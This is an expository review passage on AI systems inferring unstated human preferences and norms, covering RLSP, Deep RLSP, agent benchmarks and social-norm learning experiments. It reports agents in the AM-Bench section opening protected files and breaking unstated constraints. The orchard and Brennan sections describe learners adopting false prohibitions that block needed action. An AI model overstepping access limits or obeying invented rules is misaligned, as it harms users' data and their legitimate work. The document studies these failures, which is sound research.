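| World | Instruction alone | Penalty on any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
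|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, with the train in the instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, with the train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

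In the first world, the agent is told to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. RLSP learned a penalty for broken vases, so the agent walked around it. RLSP also learned a small reward for standing on carpets, which Alice didn't care about, because the paths she could have taken usually crossed one.

The second world adds a toy train that runs on a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalised for any deviation broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place and so stops changing the scene. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since no preference about it helped to explain the present state.

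The apple world tests whether the robot can find a task by itself when it is given no instruction. The basket holds two apples but was empty when Alice started, so a robot using RLSP inferred that she wanted apples there and kept picking them. The penalties gave the robot no reason to pick any. Shah and colleagues are not sure that the ability to infer a task is desirable, because a robot might pursue the inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

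In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. The room started with two, but only one is left and the train is still running. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. When the instruction mentioned only the purple door, robots with these penalties let the train run down. RLSP inferred that Alice had already used a battery, so its robot delivered the other one. The room would look nearly the same whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries, so RLSP could not distinguish between the two goals.

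Shah and colleagues built these worlds to show the properties of their method and tuned the balance between the instruction and the other rewards for every algorithm. The table therefore shows which kinds of problem each method can handle, not how often it would succeed in a real house.

### The far-away vase

In the last world, Alice walked from the bottom-left corner to her goal by a route far from the vase. The robot had a different goal, and the vase stood on its shortest path. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. With either penalty, the robot avoided the vase, because the penalties depend on what the robot would change and not on where Alice had been.

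RLSP's inference was right. Nobody had an opportunity to break the vase, so its survival is no evidence that anyone cared about it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the same world to check that an algorithm learns nothing significant about vases. The robot goes wrong afterwards, when it treats a weight of zero as permission to break the vase.

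A weight of zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care about something or that the robot has no evidence of whether she does. Suppose Alice walked past 100 paper cups, with an equally good route round each, and squashed 50 of them. That is good evidence that she doesn't mind squashing cups. Under the same normal prior as before, the estimated weight is zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The estimated weight for the far-away vase is also zero, but its standard deviation is still 1, because the robot has learned nothing about it. RLSP outputs only the best estimate, which is the same for both.

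A robot that kept track of this uncertainty could behave better. It might act as if each weight were one standard deviation worse than the estimate, which is −0.2 for a cup and −1 for the vase. If each detour reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot would squash the cups but walk round the vase. Shah and colleagues describe a slower version of their algorithm that samples many plausible rewards instead of choosing one, and suggest using it to plan cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice. But in their first experiments with it, they averaged the samples into a single estimate, which discards the uncertainty.

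### Not knowing where Alice started, or when

A real robot would seldom know where the previous occupant had started. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. RLSP still succeeded wherever it had before, and it also avoided the far-away vase, because some of the possible pasts now began at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to Alice's goal ran through the vase.

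An intact vase suggests that Alice takes care not to break it, but this evidence is weak if the robot doesn't know whether she walked past it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that all ten of her trips passed the vase and a 50% chance that none did. If an indifferent person has a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each pass, she would leave it intact with probability 0.5 + 0.5/1,024. An intact vase is therefore only about twice as likely if Alice is careful as if she is indifferent. If the chance that the trips passed the vase is 90%, the ratio is just under 10. More trips would barely raise these ratios, because the main alternative explanation is that Alice never walked past the vase.

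If Alice started in the bottom-left corner, even this small amount of evidence is false, because it comes from trips she never made. The robot happened to protect something valuable, but it might protect a cobweb in an unused corner for the same reason. Uncertainty about where she started can also correct mistakes. It almost eliminated the spurious reward for carpets, because in many of the additional possible pasts Alice did not cross a carpet.

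The robot must also assume how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two steps could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it overestimates the evidence that she cares about the vase. For example, if it assumes 20 trips past the vase when there were 10, it gets a ratio of about a million instead of 1,024. In the experiments, RLSP still tended to infer correctly what not to do, because the things it protected did matter to Alice. But the same error would also exaggerate the evidence for a rule that did not exist.

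Overestimating the time has the opposite effect for tasks that need action. If Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it seems she hardly wanted apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery world, the only explanation was that she had waited until the 98th step to supply the battery, which fits no sensible preference.

People value some things that their own actions never put at risk. Shah and colleagues mention atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there or take care to preserve, so RLSP would not learn that it matters. A room can also be in a state that nobody wants, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a man whose room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it.

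### Combining what people did with a general caution

The robot still has to weigh what it has inferred against what Alice asks it to do. RLSP adds the inferred reward to a weighted reward for following her instruction. These tend to conflict because the inferred reward is likely to be highest in the present state, which Alice's efforts led to, but she gives an instruction when she wants something to change.

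Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the prior for the inferred reward. This performed about as well as simple addition, though addition was slightly more robust. As a third option, they suggest separating Alice's own task from the conditions she respects while doing it, so that the robot keeps only the conditions. One way would be to assume that several people with different goals shaped the room while respecting the same conditions. This resembles learning one constraint from experts with several tasks.

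Choosing the weight can be difficult. When Lindner and colleagues reran the grid worlds, they increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew that each instruction alone would lead to bad behaviour, information that a robot in a house would not have.

Combining the inferred reward with a general penalty on irreversible changes, which Shah and colleagues did not test, might handle both the far-away vase and the batteries. Suppose the penalty is 1 per irreversible change, and the robot has inferred a reward of 3 for keeping the train running. Delivering the last battery then gains 2 overall. The robot has inferred nothing about the far-away vase, so if breaking it gains 0.5 by avoiding a detour, the penalty turns that into a loss of 0.5. The robot therefore delivers the battery and leaves the vase intact. But a penalty of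 4 would stop it from delivering the battery, and a penalty of 0.3 would let it break the vase, so someone must still decide how cautious the robot should be where there is no evidence.

### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP only works in worlds small enough for it to calculate every possible past. Deep RLSP, its successor by Lindner and colleagues, samples pasts instead. It trains one neural network to predict which action Alice just took, given the state she ended up in, and another to predict the state before that action. The robot alternates between the two networks to simulate backwards one step at a time. It then simulates forwards from the earlier state using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the reward's weights until the backward and forward simulations contain the same features.

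If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulations break it. The backward simulations start from an intact vase, so they never include a broken one. This mismatch raises the estimated reward for an intact vase.

The features come from a network trained on random behaviour to summarise states. Learning them from the observed state as well would fail, because one state is too little evidence. The resulting reward might be high for that exact state and low for all others.

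Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP on the grid worlds when it used the original hand-written features. A simpler method that rewarded any resemblance to the observed state behaved differently, and in the battery world it learned that the batteries should not be used.

The main tests measured whether simulated robots could learn to move from snapshots of a skilled one. The table gives their average reward when they learned from a single snapshot.

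| Task | Skilled robot | Deep RLSP | Rewarding resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forwards (cheetah) | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backwards (cheetah) | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hop forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful in every task, but the simpler method did better in three of them. A snapshot includes speeds as well as positions, so copying the snapshot of a running cheetah is nearly the same as running. Simulating the past helped more with complex skills. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, only Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over.

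These robot tests were about learning skills. The evidence that Deep RLSP can avoid side effects comes from the grids, where people wrote the features by hand. Errors in the backward simulation also accumulate, and the results got worse when Lindner and colleagues went back 30 steps instead of 10. This is a problem for the vase, because its survival is informative only if people have had many chances to break it, and ten steps might not take the robot back to the last time someone crossed the room.

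### Software agents and unstated requirements

AI agents that work on phones and computers face the same gap between what people ask for and what they expect. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well these agents respect unstated requirements. Neither benchmark shows the agents recordings of people at work, so the scores reflect general knowledge and how readily the agents check, not their ability to infer constraints from demonstrations.

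In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user would expect the agent to spare active projects and files without a backup, and the agent can find out which files these are. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement on a list.

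The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios and met an average of 72.7% of each scenario's requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 56 scenarios with a risk of severe, irreversible harm, passing 50% of them. These rates understate how agents would do on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and another passed. The agents also could not ask the user questions.

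In the partial failures that the researchers examined, the agents could have discovered what they needed to know. Often they didn't look around before acting, for example to check the calendar for conflicts. They also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. RLSP, by contrast, assumes that a robot has already seen the whole room.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared clear and incomplete instructions for the same 48 tasks. It tested five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and context). The table covers the conditions that varied only the constraints, such as a ban on opening protected files.

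| Constraints in the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents could still finish the task without being told the constraints, but every run that finished broke at least one of them. This result looks worse than it is. In a scheduling task, the version without constraints also removed the warnings from the restricted tools' descriptions and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. A new employee given those instructions would probably have opened the protected file too. The ambiguous condition tests judgement better. In the same task, it kept a general ban on clearly secret material but described the protected files as part of the submission process. Across all the tasks, agents obeyed the constraints in less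 than half of the ambiguous runs.

Agents rarely asked about a missing constraint in a way that would have helped. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every run in which they asked a question had gone as well as one with full instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Missing constraints are harder to notice than a missing goal because an agent can finish the job without them.

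Recordings of people doing the same work could fill part of this gap. The agents working without the constraints violated them in about 95% of runs, which is a rough estimate of how often an unconstrained worker would. If an employee with the same tools, and as much reason to use them, completed one run without opening a protected file, that would favour a rule against opening it by about 21 to 1, and two such runs would favour it by about 450 to 1.

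## Litter, trays and a shared orchard: inferring a community's rules from its members

An employee who never opens a protected file may be obeying a rule, or may just have no interest in the file. If a dozen colleagues with different jobs all leave it alone, lack of interest becomes a less likely explanation, because tastes vary from person to person while a norm is a rule of conduct shared by the whole group.

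Suppose 30% of people hate litter too much to ever drop any, and everyone else would drop some at 20% of opportunities if no norm forbade it. If a newcomer watches one person pass up 100 opportunities, the evidence favours a norm by a factor of only about 3.3, because that person may be one of the 30%. Watching the same person for longer would not raise the factor. Watching ten people pass up ten opportunities each would give a factor of about 18,000.

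This calculation assumes that the ten people's tastes are independent. If they all want the same thing, they will also avoid the same things even without a norm, just as both kinds of expert in the grid did not visit dry cells away from their shared destination.

### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people separate norms from individual wants in this way. They showed two illustrated stories to each of 200 people recruited online in the United States. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery walks down a street holding crumpled paper and drops it in front of Darcy. The observer in each story either objects or keeps quiet.

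For each story, Tan and Ong randomly divided the participants into five groups. Four groups supplied the inputs to a Bayesian model by rating how likely the norm was, how likely each character was to want the tray returned or the paper dropped, and how likely each action was given various combinations of norm and want. The fifth group saw what the characters did, then judged how likely the norm and the wants were. Tan and Ong used the first four groups' ratings to calculate what the fifth group should have concluded, and compared this with its actual answers.

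They did this for three theories of how norms affect behaviour and for two simpler models that left out either norms or wants. The last two columns give the correlation between each model's conclusions and people's average judgments.

| Model | How a norm affects behaviour | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | It changes what people want and also affects their actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
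| Joint effect | It affects actions directly but leaves wants alone | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | It affects actions only by changing what people want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wants only | There is no norm in the model | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | There are no wants in the model | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, mainly because of the separate ratings. People thought a norm would change what the characters wanted, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought two people with the same want would act differently with and without a norm, which contradicts desire mediation. The correlations support this conclusion for the litter story but not for the tray story, where both rival models fitted better and a model without norms did equally well. Each correlation was also calculated from only a handful of average judgments.

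The litter story may separate the models better because a prohibition usually goes against what someone wants. When Avery drops the paper, the desire mediation model attributes this mostly to Avery's wish to be rid of it, so the probability it assigns to a norm existing falls less than people's confidence did.

Many participants were sure of both norms before anyone in the stories acted, so good behaviour could raise their confidence only a little. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to violations than of how they learn from restraint. Tan and Ong suggest repeating it in an unfamiliar setting, where people would have no idea what the norms were.

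### What a rebuke adds

In both stories, people became less confident in the norm after the violation, and more confident again if the onlooker objected. An invented example shows why. A newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance of a norm against littering. People holding rubbish drop it 10% of the time if there is a norm and 40% if there is none. Onlookers object to littering 30% of the time if there is a norm. Without one, they still object 5% of the time because some of them personally dislike litter.

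| What the newcomer sees | Probability of a norm afterwards |
|---|---|
| Someone keeps hold of their rubbish | 60% |
| Someone drops it | 20% |
| Someone drops it and an onlooker says nothing | 16% |
| Someone drops it and an onlooker objects | 60% |
| Someone drops it and two onlookers object independently | 90% |

In this example, one violation with two objections is about as strong evidence for the rule as five or six people holding on to their rubbish. A learner that assumes perfect obedience, like Scobee and Sastry's, would have reduced the rule's probability to zero after the violation, and no number of objections could have raised it again.

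A newcomer who sees a rebuke doesn't need to know how often people would litter if they were free to, as one relying on absences alone would. The rebuke also often identifies what was wrong, whereas an absence fits many possible rules. But nobody is rebuked over a norm that everybody keeps, so the newcomer must still learn the best-kept norms from what people don't do. A single rebuke may also express only one person's dislike, which is why the second onlooker in the table adds so much.

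### Coincidence or pattern

Outside research on norms, *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* tested how people interpret not seeing an event when it could be impossible or just not have happened yet. In two experiments, the researchers varied how surprising the absence was and asked people to judge the pattern in the data. People dismissed some absences as coincidence and took others as a sign of a real pattern, much as a simple Bayesian model predicts. So people seem to consider how often they should have seen the event, at least when the experiment makes this clear.

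Many norms are exceptions to something generally allowed. For example, visitors to a park might feed the ducks but never the swans. *Learning absence exceptions to general rules* (Hsu and Chater, 2009) examines how people learn such exceptions when they see only examples of what occurs.

### When no rule mentions an act

A newcomer will also meet situations for which there are no examples of right or wrong behavior. Philosophers distinguish two defaults for such cases: natural liberty, which permits whatever no rule forbids, and residual prohibition, which forbids whatever no rule permits.

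Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people small sets of invented rules and then asked about a case the rules didn't cover. People who had learned prohibitions tended to assume that anything not forbidden was allowed (natural liberty), while those who had learned permissions tended to assume that anything not explicitly allowed was forbidden (residual prohibition). The second tendency was less reliable, since in two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, answers after learning permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In another study, with 93 participants, some people learned one prohibition and one permission, and their answers were closer to those of people who had learned only prohibitions.

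Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with adults and extended it to duties and to young children. Participants read about a farm where older mice teach younger ones a book of just two rules, about the red barn and the yellow barn. They then judged whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn. Adults answered on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), and children aged four to six said whether it was okay.

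| The two rules | Adults' average rating of the green barn | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

After learning duties, adults leaned towards allowing the visit, although their average was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. Most children thought Marky should stay out. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children tend to enforce norms strictly and to confuse what someone ought to do with what they can do. They also note that the adults' answers may reflect a Western emphasis on personal choice.

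The different defaults make sense if learners assume that the teacher is informed and trying to be helpful. Suppose an older mouse always names two barns that mice may visit. If only the red and yellow barns are allowed, it must name those two. If the green barn is also allowed, there are three possible pairs, and a mouse choosing at random would name red and yellow only a third of the time. Omitting the green barn therefore favours a ban on it by 3 to 1. If the mouse names two forbidden barns instead, the same reasoning favours permission by 3 to 1. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers this way, saying that a barn that was off limits would have had its own rule.

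People going about their own business do not choose their actions to teach a newcomer. A newcomer who treats those actions as a complete list of what is allowed will conclude that anything unseen is forbidden, an inference called residual prohibition. Forbidding every state missing from the recordings during a search is the same mistake. Rebukes are more like a list of prohibitions, so a newcomer who has heard many rebukes, but none for a particular act, has some reason to think the act is allowed.

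Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits a changing society because people can try new things without first finding a rule that permits them. But the default need not be the same for every act. In their later paper, *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people were less inclined to assume that an unmentioned act was permitted if it could cause harm. A robot with this tendency would be less likely to walk through an unfamiliar vase than to step on an unfamiliar rug.

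### A newcomer in the orchard

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated a newcomer who has to work out a set of norms by watching. Four agents live beside a river and several apple orchards. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", a role the others can recognise by its appearance.

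Three of the agents already know the norms. The main test has two prohibitions and three duties. For example, agents must not take apples from someone else's territory, cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. Otherwise, each agent tries to collect as many apples as possible. The newcomer watches for 300 steps and considers 68 possible norms (31 prohibitions and 37 duties). It first gives each a 5% probability, and obeys any norm whose probability reaches 95%.

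#### How the newcomer updates its beliefs

For each possible norm, the newcomer works out how the other agents would plan if they knew that norm and wanted to follow it. It assumes that they are noisily rational, so each point an action loses makes it about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others. It then raises the probability of norms that made the observed action more likely and lowers that of the others.

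Suppose an agent has five equally good moves, and a possible norm forbids one of them. In the simulation, an agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition, so the norm would reduce the chance of that move from 20% to about 8%. Each time the agent chooses one of the other four moves, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.14. Raising the norm's probability from 5% to 95% takes 44 such choices. If the agent makes the supposedly forbidden move, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.4, which cancels the effect of six or seven of those choices. The newcomer can therefore learn a norm that people occasionally break, much like the soft constraints of the highway drivers.

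Because the newcomer can watch three agents, it gathers evidence quickly. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error without planning need millions.

#### More watching, more false norms

It also learned many norms that did not exist. Recall is the share of the real norms that the newcomer accepted, and precision is the share of the accepted norms that were real. The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from these averages.

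| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Norms accepted | False norms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 7 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 12 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 9 |

About a third of the norms the newcomer accepted were real. It accepts a norm only if it judges the norm at least 95% likely to be real, so at least 95% would have been real if its probabilities had been accurate. When only one norm was in force, 6% of the norms it had accepted after 300 steps were real.

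More demonstrations reduced false prohibitions in the grid experiments, but here longer observation made the problem worse. Most of the false norms matched behaviour that had a lasting cause other than a norm, so each further step seemed to confirm them.

Some of them were harmless. The list includes a separate duty to clean the river at each of seven levels of dirtiness from 30% to 60%, and a cleaner who always cleans it when it is more than 30% dirty also does so when it is more than 35% or 40% dirty. One real duty could therefore lead a learner to infer six others that demand nothing extra. A learner that weighed the norms together would find that the 30% duty already explains the cleaning. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer judges each norm as if it were the only one in force, because comparing every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too long.

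#### The ban on moving beside a dirty river

A more troublesome false norm prohibited moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept the river cleaner than that, so the newcomer never saw what anyone did when it was dirtier. Under the basic calculation, nobody had an opportunity to break the norm, so the absence of movement should not have counted as evidence for it.

The newcomer's method probably found evidence for the ban because it evaluates plans, not just single acts. Agents who would have to stop moving above 55% would have a good reason to keep the river clean, so regular cleaning would be expected under such a ban. The real cause was the cleaner's duty, but a learner that considers one norm at a time cannot attribute the cleaning to that duty and stop counting it as evidence for the ban. Oldenburg and Tan call cases like this "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

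The error has no effect as long as the cleaner keeps working. If the cleaner stopped, the river would pass 55% and the newcomer would stand still when somebody else needed to walk over and clean the river.

#### The duty that looked optional

The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often didn't manage it in time. The newcomer took the missed payments as a sign that the duty didn't exist.

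For example, suppose the farmer pays on 4 of 10 occasions, and a farmer with no duty would pay on 10% of occasions. A newcomer who expects a dutiful farmer to pay 90% of the time will find the evidence 81 to 1 against a duty. If the newcomer knows that even a dutiful farmer manages to pay only 40% of the time, the same evidence is about 22 to 1 in favour of a duty. As with the car and the tree, the inference depends on what the demonstrator was able to do. Oldenburg and Tan point out that people regard many duties as binding even though they are hard to fulfil.

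Rebukes could have corrected this mistake. If the cleaner had complained whenever the farmer missed a payment, each complaint would have given the newcomer evidence of the duty to pay. These experiments did not include rebukes, but Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding them because they would provide both evidence of a norm and a motive for keeping it.

#### How a false norm becomes a real one

In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and learned from one another. Each agent tried out possible norms for 15 steps at a time, choosing them according to its current beliefs. The others saw this behaviour, took it as evidence of a norm, and began to behave the same way. The agents often agreed on norms that nobody had introduced.

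The ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty was among the most common pointless norms, and seems to have emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. In 6 runs the agents agreed not to move while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan attribute these norms partly to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in. An agent that arrived later would be right to infer such a norm, because the others now hold it and expect everyone to keep it, even though it began as a misreading.

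Prohibitions also survived better than duties when older agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. New agents learned a norm against taking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties were not reliably passed on even with lifetimes of 600 steps. Everyone in the orchard shows restraint all the time, whereas a young cleaner can learn the cleaner's duty only from the one other cleaner. Agents also chose which norms to follow afresh every ten steps and sometimes gave up a duty halfway through, which made duties even harder to pass on.

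### Fixed prohibitions and learned dispositions

A newcomer that has inferred a prohibition must decide how strictly to follow it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this choice for an AI agent that learns from what people reward rather than from what they leave undone. In their example, someone asks an assistant to share a document, and the assistant can either complete the task by sending it or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it.

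A learned disposition starts with imaginary past experience, α occasions on which people rewarded sending and β on which they rewarded withholding. If people never reward sending this kind of document, the chance that the agent sends it after n real occasions is

α / (α + β + n).

With α and β both equal to 1, the chance is 50% at first, 8% after 10 occasions and 0.7% after 139. It never reaches zero, and it falls slowly enough that the expected total number of violations grows without limit. Raising β makes the agent more cautious from the start. A fixed prohibition is the case where β is infinite, so no experience can change the agent's behaviour.

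Brennan and colleagues compare these options over 139 occasions. The second and third columns assume the designer is right and people never reward sending the document. The last column assumes the designer is wrong and people reward sending it 5% of the time. That column gives the chance that a group of 100 copies of the agent survives, in a model where only copies that took the rewarded action stay in use.

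| Starting point | Expected violations if the rule is right | Chance of no violation if the rule is right | Chance of survival if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 | 4.5 | 0.7% | 92% |
| α = 1, β = 100 | 0.87 | 42% | 31% |
| α = 1, β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| 99% sure that people never reward it | 0.010 | 99% | 4% |
| Fixed prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The agent in the fourth row stops being nearly certain the first time people reward sending the document, and from then on it learns like the agent in the first row. Its group of copies still usually fails, because probably none of them sent the document on that first occasion.

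Unlike a fixed prohibition, a learned disposition can also wear off. Suppose an agent with α and β equal to 1 has had 100 occasions on which people rewarded withholding the document, and then moves to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. It will probably send the document at least once in the first 12 occasions there, and after 100 it will be as likely to send it as to withhold it.

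Brennan and colleagues conclude that a fixed prohibition makes most sense when one violation could be disastrous and the designer is confident about the rule. By that standard, few of the norms that Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer accepted should become permanent, since about two thirds of them were false. But the survival figures depend on the harsh assumption that copies which refuse a rewarded task disappear entirely. If those copies keep part of the reward, a third policy can do well. Under this policy, the agent estimates how often people reward the act, refuses every time while the estimate is below a threshold, and changes its behaviour if the estimate rises above it.

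The newcomer in the orchard already works much like this, since it fully obeys any norm whose probability is above 95% and can drop the norm if that probability falls. But the agent that Brennan and colleagues describe learns after every occasion which action people rewarded, even if it took the other one. A newcomer who obeys a false prohibition can't learn from its own behaviour that the prohibition is false. It has to see somebody else do the forbidden thing without anyone objecting, and it will never see anyone walk beside a river that is more than 55% dirty as long as the cleaner keeps the river clean.
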